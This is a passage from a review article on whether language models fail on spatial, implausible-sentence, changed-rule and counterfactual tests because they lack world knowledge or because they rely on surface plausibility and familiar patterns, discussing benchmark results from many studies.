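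Success on spatial tasks can be just as superficial. In tests by Pan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B scored 90% in English on yes-or-no questions about whether a rotation was consistent, but 0–3% in most other languages. A rotation has the same effect in any language, so the English score probably reflects either a preference for one answer or the familiarity of the wording. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) argues that most research on spatial reasoning measures only whether answers are correct, which gives little insight into whether the model used a structured representation of space or shallow rules about wording.

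The domain ranking fits both explanations. Models may score low on physical items because writers omit physical facts, leaving the models without that knowledge, or because word associations help less with these items. The spatial scores are the weakest evidence of missing knowledge because spatial items also require the most reasoning. Low scores on physical relations are somewhat better evidence, provided that the items need only one reasoning step and the answer key is correct.

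### Spatial tests of newer models

*EWoK* excludes closed models, which people can use only through a company's interface, to promote clear reporting of training data. Later researchers have also used the test on open models whose training they can study. For example, *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) used it to track how knowledge develops during training, assuming that a model needs to understand physical properties before it can interpret certain comparisons.

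More demanding tests from 2026 still show large spatial weaknesses, but these are harder to trace to missing facts. *SpatialWorld* (2026) tested how well models that process images and text carry out tasks in three-dimensional environments. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best on the physical tasks but completed only 14.4% of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the digital tasks, with 39.0%.

A model with good knowledge can still have a low completion rate, because one mistake can ruin a long task. A model that got each of 20 steps right 91% of the time would complete about 15% of such tasks. OpenAI's later model GPT-5.4 also did worse than GPT-5, with a completion rate close to the 9.2% of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The later model is unlikely to have had less knowledge of the physical world, so the rate must depend heavily on something else, such as how a model explores or when it stops.

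*SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) tested whether models that take images and text can predict how spatial relations will change. All of them did much worse than people, and models that were good at perceiving a static scene were not reliably good at updating it. This resembles the difference between stated facts and changed viewpoints in the text-only tests.

The study also tested models with extra training on spatial tasks. They scored 25.7–29.1%, lower than every general-purpose and proprietary model, where random answers would score 25.9%. If a lack of spatial examples were the main problem, these models should have done better than the general-purpose ones. The comparison is imperfect, because the specialised models may have started out weaker and their extra training may have covered the wrong skills.

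Two of the specialised models did especially badly on questions about whether objects are attached to each other. SenseNova-SI-1.2 scored 13.4% and SpatialLadder 9.3%. The study infers that spatial training data contains too few examples of attachment, which is a missing-knowledge explanation. But if chance on these questions is close to the overall 25.9%, and the models gave usable answers, scores this low also suggest a bias towards particular wrong options, which a lack of examples would not explain.

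## Reading sentences that say something implausible

Tests of world knowledge usually require a model to supply a fact, but "The cocktail blended the bartender" already states who blended whom, so world knowledge can only mislead. A model that answers that the bartender did the blending has either replaced the sentence with a more likely one or answered without using it. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for this error, because a model without knowledge of bartenders would have no basis for choosing that answer except a word association.

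### How people read such sentences

People make the same mistake. *Is Passive Syntax Semantically Constrained?* describes a 2003 experiment by the psycholinguist Fernanda Ferreira in which participants reversed the roles in implausible passive sentences on about 25% of trials. For example, they took "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog bit the man.

Ferreira and colleagues proposed in 2002 that people's reading is often only "good enough". On this view, people analyse a sentence only as far as the task requires and otherwise use shortcuts, such as assuming that the first noun names the doer or that the sentence describes something likely. Plausibility affects logical reasoning too, as people more readily accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion.

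The evidence for good-enough processing is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024) found 531 works that cited the proposal, but only 21 that tested it directly on healthy adults, and their results were mixed. In one German study, participants correctly judged whether a sentence was plausible but then misidentified who did the action. They could hardly have judged plausibility without working out who did what, so they may have understood the sentence and made the error when answering.

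A rival account treats some misreadings as sensible corrections. According to the noisy-channel model, which Bader and Meng (2025) test in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, readers allow for the possibility that the writer made a slip:

P(intended | read) ∝ P(intended) × P(intended → read)

The first term on the right is how likely someone is to intend a given sentence, and the second is how likely a slip is to turn it into the one on the page. "The mother gave the candle the daughter" becomes sensible if "to" is added before "the daughter". In an experiment that Bader and Meng cite, people answered questions about such sentences correctly only about half the time, compared with nearly 100% for plausible versions. They seldom misread "The ball kicked the girl", which would take a larger slip to produce from a sensible sentence. *Do large language models resemble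 humans in language use?* (2023) reports that an early version of ChatGPT gave a nonliteral reading to 92% of sentences like the one about the candle, a higher rate than people did.

People also rely more on plausibility when the grammar is harder. In *The Principle of Least Effort and Comprehension of Spoken Sentences*, Ayasse, Hodson and Wingfield (2021) played sentences to 20 younger and 40 older adults. Implausibility hurt comprehension more in sentences like "The eagle that the rabbit attacked was large" than in sentences like "The rabbit that attacked the eagle was large". Older adults did no better than chance on the harder kind. Pupils widen with mental effort, and younger adults' pupils widened less when the listeners gave the plausible but wrong reading than when they gave the right one. Relying on plausibility seems to have saved them effort.

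### Reading while doing sums

If effort matters for people, a second task might push a language model towards the likely reading too. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, inserted sums between the words of a sentence, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender x5633". They used three conditions:

- The model reads the sentence without sums and answers a yes-or-no question about it.
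- The model reads the sentence with sums, ignores them and answers the question.
- The model reads the sentence with sums, solves them and answers the question.

The third condition uses the same sentence as the second but also requires the model to do sums. Emura and Sugawara measured the gap between accuracy on plausible and implausible sentences in each condition, then checked whether it grew when the model had to do the sums. They discarded trials with wrong sums, so a model could not do well by skipping them. They also dropped types of sentence that a model could not reliably understand even without the sums.

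They tested seven models on what were, before these exclusions, 2,560 sentence–question pairs. Solving the sums made OpenAI's GPT-4o less accurate on implausible sentences in four of the six remaining sentence types. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini showed a similar but small effect, with accuracy staying near 100%. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 generally got worse as soon as the sums appeared, even when told to ignore them, and solving them made no clear further difference.

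Sentence length alone is unlikely to explain why models misread implausible sentences. *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (Asami and Sugawara, 2024) found that longer sentences lowered accuracy but did not increase the effect of plausibility.

When the question described the implausible event in the sentence, such as "Did the cocktail blend the bartender?", all seven models wrongly answered "no" more often under load. A model that had replaced the sentence with its likely version should also wrongly answer "yes" to "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" Only GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini showed a larger plausibility gap on this second kind of question. The other four may instead have rejected the first kind because it was strange.

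A model that ignored the sentence and judged the question by its plausibility would make both errors, but its errors would not depend on the sentence's grammar. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, however, erred most often on sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift", and GPT-4o also often failed on passives. Dropping the small grammatical words from either kind of sentence leaves a likely event in the right order, such as "chef send friend gift" or "bartender blend cocktail". These models therefore seem to have used the main words and their order without reliably using "to", "was" and "by".

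The models could answer such questions without sums, so this is good evidence that they relied on surface plausibility, not that they lacked knowledge. It is less certain how the sums affected them. The prompt for the third condition told models to prioritize the arithmetic over the question about the sentence, so they may have been following that instruction rather than running short of some resource. A condition with the same instruction but trivial sums would help separate these explanations. But errors peaked with 30-digit numbers, which suggests that the amount of work mattered.

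Emura and Sugawara also tried the task on people, using only one-digit sums:

| Sentence | No sums | Sums ignored | Sums solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Implausible | 92% | 84% | 75% |

The gap grew from about 3 points to 6, as it did for some of the models. But only 14 of the 33 participants met the inclusion criteria, too few for a statistical test.

### Clauses inside clauses

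Grammar can make a sentence harder to read even when the reader has no second task. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", one clause sits inside another. Nesting another clause gives "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed", and the reader has to match three nouns with three verbs in reverse order.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests models with 9,720 questions about 360 sentences, each with one to six nested clauses. Half the sentences are plausible. In the other half, each character does what another one normally does; for example, a mailman seats a waiter and the waiter delivers mail. A model that tracked only the grammar should do equally well on both kinds.

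Averaged over all questions and three models without reasoning, accuracy was similar for plausible and implausible sentences at one and two nested clauses. A gap opened at three and passed 9 points at six. It was much larger on the easiest questions, which asked what somebody did or who did something to whom. The study's accuracy tables give these gaps in percentage points:

| Nested clauses | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
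|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | −1.1 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 23.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 34.0 | 32.9 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 32.9 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| 6 | 37.9 | 21.9 | 25.5 |

On these questions, Gemini and DeepSeek already did better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones at two nested clauses, and the gap stopped growing at four or five. There is no single depth at which models stop relying on grammar.

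The effect also depended on the type of question. Plausibility made almost no difference (1.8 points) to accuracy on questions such as "What did the entity that was startled do?", although these also require the model to match nouns with verbs. On questions about the consequence of a character's involvement, models were right more often for implausible sentences (20.4%) than for plausible ones (14.8%). Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations led models away from the actual chain of events. Both scores are so low, though, that the difference could also come from something else, such as how often a model answered "none".

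The plausible and implausible sentences in this comparison have the same structure but different words, a weakness the cocktail sentences do not share. One implausible sentence ends in the verbs "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared", while a plausible one with the same depth of nesting ends in "hissed at saw caught died". Rare verbs and verbs of several words are harder to separate, and more of them pile up as the nesting deepens, so the choice of verbs, rather than plausibility, may explain part of the widening gap. A better measure would be the share of wrong answers that name the character who normally performs the action.

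Some of the written reasoning shows this kind of error. When asked what a bicycle did, Gemini chose "cycled around" because it made sense, although the grammar required "orbited". Reasoning still helped a lot overall. At six nested clauses, it raised Claude's accuracy on the easiest implausible questions from 43.0% to 91.9% and cut the gap between plausible and implausible questions from 37.9 points to 2.7. Claude must therefore have had most of the grammatical knowledge it needed. On the harder questions at that depth, reasoning helped Gemini and DeepSeek more with plausible sentences than with implausible ones, so it does not reliably remove the advantage of plausible sentences.

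Madhusudan and colleagues contrast the models with people, for whom plausibility helped at some depths and hurt at another. But they tested only 24 volunteers, with one sentence and three people for each combination of depth and plausibility. The larger experiment by Ayasse and colleagues is better evidence, and it suggests that people, like models, rely more on plausibility when the grammar is difficult.

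### When plausibility should decide

In both of these experiments, the grammar determines the right answer and plausibility is a distraction. But when a sentence has two grammatical readings, plausibility is a sensible way to choose between them. Karakaş (2026) tested this in Turkish in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*. One sentence mentions a fashion model's bodyguard and says that somebody ran away from reporters. The word order allows either the fashion model or the bodyguard to be the one who ran, but the fashion model is more likely.

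Karakaş wrote 40 such sentences. Separate ratings confirmed that world knowledge favoured the first of the two people in half of them and the second in the other half. Karakaş had answers from 86 native speakers after excluding 16 people with unusual response times. Karakaş tested the models by comparing the average log-probability per token they gave to two continuations, one for each reading, rather than by asking them questions.

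The "high" reading in the results below attaches the description to the main noun, which is the bodyguard in the example:

| | Sentences | High reading chosen when knowledge favours the low one | High reading chosen when knowledge favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 26.3% | 65.2% |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 40 | 30% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-Turkish | 40 | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 (pilot) | 90% | 70% |

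Plausibility changed people's responses by 38.9 points. Turkish GPT-2's responses did not change at all, and the small change in the DeepSeek model's responses could easily be due to chance. Qwen3's responses changed in the opposite direction from people's.

The Qwen3 result comes from only ten sentences of each kind, and the difference between nine choices and seven is not significant. In a pilot this small, even a shift as large as people's, such as from three choices out of ten to seven, would not have been significant. The sizes of the log-probability differences do give a significant result in the wrong direction (p ≈ 0.03), but the two groups contain different sentences, so a few odd continuations could have produced it.

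Karakaş argues that models may have the relevant knowledge without applying it when they resolve an ambiguity. The experiment does not establish this, because it includes no separate question about whether fashion models or bodyguards are more likely to flee reporters. Turkish GPT-2 and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model may lack that knowledge. Qwen3 is stronger, but it was trained to follow instructions, and log-probabilities alone can understate the knowledge of such models. Karakaş also left out the strongest models for Turkish. The result is therefore good evidence that these three models, scored in this way, made little proper use of plausibility, but it is weak evidence about why they did so.

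### Why a fixed default does not fit

A simple default to the plausible reading cannot explain the models' answers, because the same model could read an implausible sentence correctly in one condition and wrongly in another. A model that always chose the plausible reading would get the cocktail sentence wrong with or without sums and would do very well in Turkish, but none of the models showed this pattern.

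A subtler version of the idea fits the first two experiments. Suppose that a model gives plausibility a constant weight, w, and that the grammar supports the literal reading with strength g. In logarithms, the noisy-channel formula then gives, for an implausible sentence:

log-odds of the likely reading = w − g

Let w, the weight given to plausibility, be 2. If the grammar is easy to follow and g is 5, the model misreads about 5% of implausible sentences. If extra work or nesting reduces g to 3, it misreads 27%. In both cases it reads more than 99% of plausible sentences correctly, because the grammar and plausibility agree. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of sentence grows from about 5 points to 26, although w stays the same. A widening gap can therefore mean that the model is following the grammar less reliably, even if it gives plausibility no more weight than before.

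The Turkish sentences can distinguish these possibilities because the grammar allows both readings. If g is 0 and there is no other bias, a model with a plausibility weight w of 2 would choose the likelier reading 88% of the time. Averaged over the two kinds of sentence, people chose it about 69% of the time, Turkish GPT-2 50%, the DeepSeek model 55% and Qwen3 40%. These results make it unlikely that all models share a constant weight on plausibility.

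The three experiments do not rule out that a single model gives plausibility a constant weight, because no model was tested in all three. GPT-4o might use plausibility well in Turkish and still misread the cocktail sentence while doing sums. Testing the same model on both kinds of sentence would also show whether fixing one failure worsens the other. Training a model to disregard plausibility could help it accept that the cocktail blended the bartender, but would leave it little basis for deciding who ran away from the reporters.

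## Familiar tasks under changed rules

In a changed-rule test, a model has to carry out a familiar task under an unusual convention, whereas reading "The cocktail blended the bartender" correctly requires accepting one unlikely event. The usual steps still work, but they lead to a different answer. The prompt normally states the new rule, so the model doesn't need to know it beforehand. Unlike the premise that Paris is in Italy, the rule doesn't contradict a fact, because a convention is neither true nor false.

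*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the design with the sum 27 + 62. A column carries over at ten in ordinary base 10 but at nine in base 9, where the highest digit is 8.

| Step | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right column, 7 + 2 | Nine: write 9, carry nothing | Nine: write 0, carry 1 |
| Left column, 2 + 6 | Eight: write 8 | Eight plus the carried 1 is nine: write 0, carry 1 |
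| Answer | 89 | 100 |

Converting the numbers to base 10 confirms the second answer. In base 9, "27" stands for 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and "62" stands for 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. They add up to 81, or 9 × 9, which is 100 in base 9.

Anyone who understands carrying can do both sums, but a model that has only learned which answers usually follow which sums will answer 89. Some sums can't be used to distinguish understanding from memorization, such as 12 + 34, which is 46 in both base 9 and base 10 because neither column reaches nine.

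Changed-rule tests, such as arithmetic in another base, require knowledge of a procedure rather than of how objects and people behave, so they mainly test reliance on surface plausibility. A model could also fail because it never learned carrying in a form general enough for other bases, which would be the counterpart of missing world knowledge.

### Eleven tasks from 2023

Wu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, drawing, guitar chords and chess. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all of which are now more than three years old. The models usually did better than guessing under the changed rules but much worse than under the usual ones. These are some of GPT-4's results when the prompt told it to think step by step:

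| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predict what a program does | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Turn compass directions into coordinates | All directions reversed | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |

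Half the chess openings were legal, so guessing would score about 50%, and GPT-4 did hardly better than that when the pieces were swapped. The compass task was scored more strictly, because an answer counted only if all three objects were in the right place. When each object was counted separately, GPT-4 placed 36% correctly.

### Checking that the model understood the rule

A model may fail under a changed rule because it never understood the rule. Wu and colleagues tested for this with a comprehension check, a much easier question that depends on the same rule. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next (in base 9, the number after 8 is 10). For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of check for puzzles in a scrambled alphabet, in which the model must name the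 letter after a given one.

Without the check that a model understands the changed rule, errors from ignorance of the rule would look the same as errors from habit. GPT-3.5 got only 2.7% of base-11 sums right, but it also named the next number in base 11 correctly only 56% of the time. It may not have understood what base 11 was, so its failure on the sums is poor evidence of a base-10 habit. GPT-4 stated the reversed compass directions correctly every time but still put 64% of the objects in the wrong place, so it must have had the rule available and failed to apply it.

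However, a model that understands the rule well enough to pass the check may still be unable to carry out the rest of the task. If GPT-4 handled each of the two columns in a base-9 sum as reliably as it named the next number, 90% of the time, it would get both right 81% of the time. It got only 38.6% of the sums right. The extra errors could come from a base-10 habit or from trouble carrying out the procedure. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these causes, but it would help to know what share of the wrong answers would have been right in base 10.

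### Reasoning and reciting

Wu and colleagues found that models that did better under a task's usual rules tended to do better under the changed ones, and that harder versions of a task lowered both scores. For example, when the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. If the models had only memorised answers, being good at a task under the usual rules would not help them under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that some of the models' reasoning transfers between conditions, and that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum rather than excluding each other.

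The correlation is only modest support for this view, since longer sums give any method more chances for error. The four-digit score is better evidence that GPT-4 did more than recall memorised answers. There are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, so it can hardly have memorised most of the sums. It must have had some procedure for adding, though perhaps one that worked well only in base 10.

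The compass task is an exception to the correlation. GPT-4 was the best model with normal directions and the worst with reversed ones, while PaLM-2 scored 84% with normal directions and 91% with reversed ones. Performance also depended on how common the changed rule is. Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 8 is, but programmers use base 8 more, and GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8.

### Soccer with absurd rules

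Adding in base 9 takes some care even for people. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) wanted a task that anybody could do. Their method breaks a real-world scenario into symbols, actions, rules and events, then alters some of these while leaving the logic intact. They applied it to a penalty shootout with five shots per team. The model has to identify the winner from a commentary of hits and misses, which requires only counting to five and comparing two totals.

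They tested 14 models, with 100 prompts for each version of the game. Two were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra. They divided the other 12 by price. Average accuracy was:

| Version of the game | Cheaper models | More expensive models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rules | 98.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Hits earn ice cream instead of points | 98.8% | 95.0% | 100% |
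| Teams shoot a net into a ball | 98.4% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Lowest score wins | 99.2% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Misses score, hits do not | 95.6% | 84.6% | 100% |
| Misses score, and teams shoot a net into a ball | 96.4% | 83.1% | 100% |

Strange details alone had little effect on accuracy, as the ice cream and flying net examples show. Accuracy fell clearly only when missing the net scored points, which reverses the usual link between hitting the net and winning. This pattern fits reliance on surface plausibility better than a general difficulty with unfamiliar scenes.

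The drop slightly understates the problem. With random hits and misses, about a quarter of matches are draws, and these are draws whether hits or misses score. A model that counted perfectly but ignored the new rule would therefore still be right about 25% of the time. If accuracy on draws didn't change, the 9-point drop for the more expensive models is equivalent to a drop of about 12 points in matches with a winner.

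In a separate analysis, Albright and colleagues found that models tended to be less certain when they answered wrongly. They caution that this does not establish a bias towards real-world expectations, because a model can also be wrong by chance. Which wrong answers the models gave would be more informative. Each team takes five shots, so the team with more hits always has fewer misses. A model that kept counting hits instead of misses would consistently name the losing team, whereas a model that miscounted would sometimes report a draw.

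Albright and colleagues also put three solved matches in the prompt before the question. With these examples, the more expensive models' accuracy fell from 93.7% to 75.3% under the usual rules and from 84.6% to 64.9% when misses scored. Part of the drop may have occurred because the researchers drew the questions for this test from the half that models had most often got wrong. That can hardly explain why the two reasoning models fell from 100% to 91.0% when misses scored, since neither had made a mistake without the examples.

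### Reasoning models in 2026

Some changed-rule tasks had become easy for language models before 2026. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in a small set of number puzzles, regardless of the base. The models still perform differently on harder tests.

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. For example, if the alphabet begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, and "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", because the last letter moves one place along. Harder puzzles used steps of two places.

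| Model | One-place puzzles | Two-place puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes. The lower scores are harder to interpret because Long and colleagues did not include the same puzzles in the normal alphabet. Errors were also concentrated in one of the six kinds of puzzle. On two-place puzzles that required replacing one wrong letter in a sequence, Kimi K3 scored 48% and Qwen3.8 27B scored 3%. A habit of following the normal alphabet poorly explains this concentration, since all six kinds used the same scrambled alphabet.

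Repeated attempts can help show whether a model lacks an ability or uses it unreliably. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight openly available reasoning models 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem in a set covering base 7 and base 10. The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on the first attempt and 98% at least once in 32. Guessing could not produce that many right answers, so the model could add in base 7 but did so unreliably. It never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits. This could be a gap in knowledge, since base 7 has its own multiplication table, but mistakes are also more likely in a long calculation.

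The leading models have more trouble when nobody tells them the new rule. In *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), models investigate simulated worlds in which a scientific law is either real or altered. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could choose between the two formulas, it made accurate predictions after a single experiment in over 95% of cases, whether the law was real or altered. When models had to work out the formula from four observations, Astra recovered the exact formula for 66.7% of the real laws, but none of the nine models did so for any altered law.

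Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws keep models from accepting altered ones. Models could also do worse on altered laws because they can't recall the formula from a textbook, and four observations may not be enough to work it out. The test with two candidates is better evidence about habit because it provides the altered rule, and Astra had no trouble abandoning the familiar law in that test.

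### Less practice or missing ability

The main objection to changed-rule tests is that the gap may reflect less practice rather than a missing ability. Models have seen far more sums in base 10 than in base 9, and people are also slower and less accurate under unfamiliar rules. A person can get a few base-9 sums wrong and still understand addition. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the changed task can also be harder in itself, since base 11 has an extra digit and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. They expect people to do well under changed rules if given enough time, but they did not test this.

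Lack of practice and reliance on surface plausibility overlap as explanations, because more practice with one version of a task makes its answer habitual. The first explanation is that the model carries out the new procedure badly, and the second is that it knows the new procedure but falls back on the old answer.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, separated the effect of lacking practice with a rule from the effect of having learned a different one. They gave 11 models short programs together with formal rules for the programming language, and asked them to predict the final value of every variable. In one condition, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so "+" meant subtraction and "−" meant addition. In another, the programs used symbols from a rare ancient script, whose only meaning came from the rules. Models had little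 or no practice with either set of rules, but only the swapped symbols had an old meaning to override.

| Model | Usual symbols | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

The new symbols were much easier than the exchanged ones for most models, although lack of practice alone should have made the two about equally hard. Most models had also matched the formal rules to plain descriptions almost perfectly in a separate multiple-choice check, so they could read the rules. Together, these results are strong evidence that the symbols' old meanings interfered. Most models still lost some accuracy with the new symbols, and unfamiliarity can explain that loss. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*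 (2026) likewise reports especially poor results from open coding models under both kinds of change.

In the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro seems not to rely on the symbols' usual meanings, but only because the programs were short, typically 19 lines. On computer-generated programs of around 800 lines, it scored 69% with the usual symbols, 49% with new ones and 26% with exchanged ones. The heavier workload made it revert to the usual meanings, as happened with GPT-4o on the cocktail sentences.

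When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 worked examples of base-9 addition, its accuracy rose from 38.6% with no examples to 67.0% with two and 88.4% with 16, while its base-10 accuracy stayed close to 100%. In base 8, a single example raised accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%. Sixteen examples are very few compared with the base-10 arithmetic in the training data, so GPT-4 must already have had most of the ability it needed. The examples may have taught it the remaining steps or made the new rule harder to ignore.

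Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that the gains were levelling off, so more examples would probably not close it. This fits base 9, where going from 8 examples to 16 added only 2.6 points, but in base 11 the same increase still added 7.3 points.

Examples can also change a model's habitual answer when the prompt never states the rule. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), models saw sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 4 + 3 = 8, and then had to complete a new one. Their accuracy under this rule rose with the number of examples, even though they had learned ordinary addition in training.

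The evidence from people is thinner and gives the objection only partial support. Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell in which people did about as well with altered alphabets as with the normal one, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. Unfamiliarity alone therefore seems to make letter puzzles only a little harder for people. But people are not especially good at the harder puzzles. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), people averaged only 51.5% on two-place puzzles in a scrambled alphabet, a lower score than four of the five models that Long and colleagues tested.

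Webb and colleagues attribute GPT-4's weakness to difficulty with counting, because finding a letter's position in a scrambled alphabet requires counting along a list. GPT-4 did worse than people without code, but about as well when it could write and run code, which it used mainly to find letters' positions. However, it also usually wrote out its reasoning when it had code, whereas the prompt without code told it to give only the answer. The improvement shows that GPT-4 could work out the patterns, but not how much of its difficulty without code came from counting.

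Chess offers a way to test the objection without changing the rules. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) argues that a player who knows the rules should slow down in unfamiliar positions, and perhaps choose weaker moves, but should not start making illegal ones. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning did slow down, using about five times as many reasoning tokens as in familiar positions, but it still proposed illegal moves in more than 10% of the unfamiliar ones. Lack of practice does not easily explain these errors, because the rules are the same in every position. However, the study did not test people on these positions, and following the rules also requires keeping track of the board, which may be harder when the pieces stand in unusual places.

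## Premises that contradict stored facts

A question with a counterfactual premise differs from a sum in base 9 because the model must set aside some stored facts while still relying on others.

### What a counterfactual question requires

One of the questions in the study by Yamin and colleagues asks what language people would speak in Paris if the city were in Spain. Answering it takes four steps:

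1. Accept the premise that Paris is in Spain.
2. Suspend the facts it overturns, such as that Paris is in France and that Parisians speak French.
3. Keep the facts it leaves alone, such as that people in Spain speak Spanish.
4. Draw the consequence, which is that Parisians would speak Spanish.

The last two steps need world knowledge, since the question never mentions Spanish. A model would fail if it ignored either its stored facts or the premise.

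Yamin and colleagues distinguish two errors. Context-ignoring is answering from stored facts as if the premise were absent. Context-overfitting is following the premise blindly, for instance by repeating a word from it. Three of their questions show what each error looks like:

| Question | Right answer | Ignoring the premise | Copying from the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Spain, what language would Parisians speak? | Spanish | French | Spain |
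| If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | Italy | France | Italy |
| If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | France | France | Canada |

A model can answer the question about Paris and Italy correctly by copying a word from the prompt, and it can answer the question about New York correctly while ignoring the premise. A test that uses only one of these kinds of question can therefore make a model that relies on one of these shortcuts look competent.

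A premise also rarely specifies which facts to keep. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether 6 would be divisible by 2 if it were a prime number. The answer is "no" if we keep the definition of a prime number, but "yes" if we keep the fact that 2 × 3 = 6.

For events, the usual rule is to keep everything that the change would not have affected. *CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, illustrates this with the assassination of President Kennedy. If Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, because Kennedy was in fact shot. But if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, and had been acting alone, Kennedy would have lived. Only the second statement is counterfactual, because it keeps the earlier events and changes the death, while the first keeps the death and changes the events before it. *CoBe* bases its rule on the work of the computer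 scientist Judea Pearl, in which a reasoner infers the background from what happened, makes the change, and then predicts what follows with the background held fixed.

### The premise or the words in it

A model may give an answer that fits the premise because it associates that answer with a word in the premise. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) gave five models, all now old, a sentence supposing that cats were vegetarians, followed by one about what families would feed their cats. They then compared the probabilities of "cabbages" and "fish". "Cabbages" follows from the premise, but the word "vegetarians" also makes it more likely by association.

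To separate the two, they wrote a second version in which the premise stayed the same but the next sentence began with "In reality". The word "vegetarians" was still there, but "fish" was now the right answer. The table gives the share of computer-generated items in which each model preferred the word that fits the premise:

| Model | No premise | Premise | Premise, then "In reality" |
|---|---|---|---|
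| GPT-2 | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3 | 14.7% | 71.3% | 28.0% |
| BERT | 35.2% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 47.2% | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 36.6% | 66.9% | 58.1% |

Adding the premise raised MPNet's preference for words like "cabbages" by about 30 percentage points, but 21 of those points remained when the sentence was about reality, so most of the apparent reasoning was word association. For GPT-3, only 13 of 57 points remained, so it must have used more than the word "vegetarians". GPT-3 did less well on a small set of items from a psychological experiment, where its preference fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that it may have done better on the generated items because the misleading word was further from the end.

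GPT-3 also had the strongest preference for "fish" when there was no premise, and Li and colleagues found that stronger knowledge was also linked to better use of the premise across individual items. This counts against the idea that stored facts and premises simply compete, since a strongly held fact should then be harder to set aside. Li and colleagues suggest that facts that appear often in the training data may also appear there in more hypothetical sentences.

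### Combining a false premise with stored facts

Yamin and colleagues tested newer models with yes-or-no questions about causes. Each prompt told the model to assume that one event causes another, and then asked about a further effect. The assumption could have four relations to what the model had stored:

| Assumption | Example | Models without extra training | GPT-4o with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
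| Reinforces a stored fact | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Adds information | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% | About 90% |
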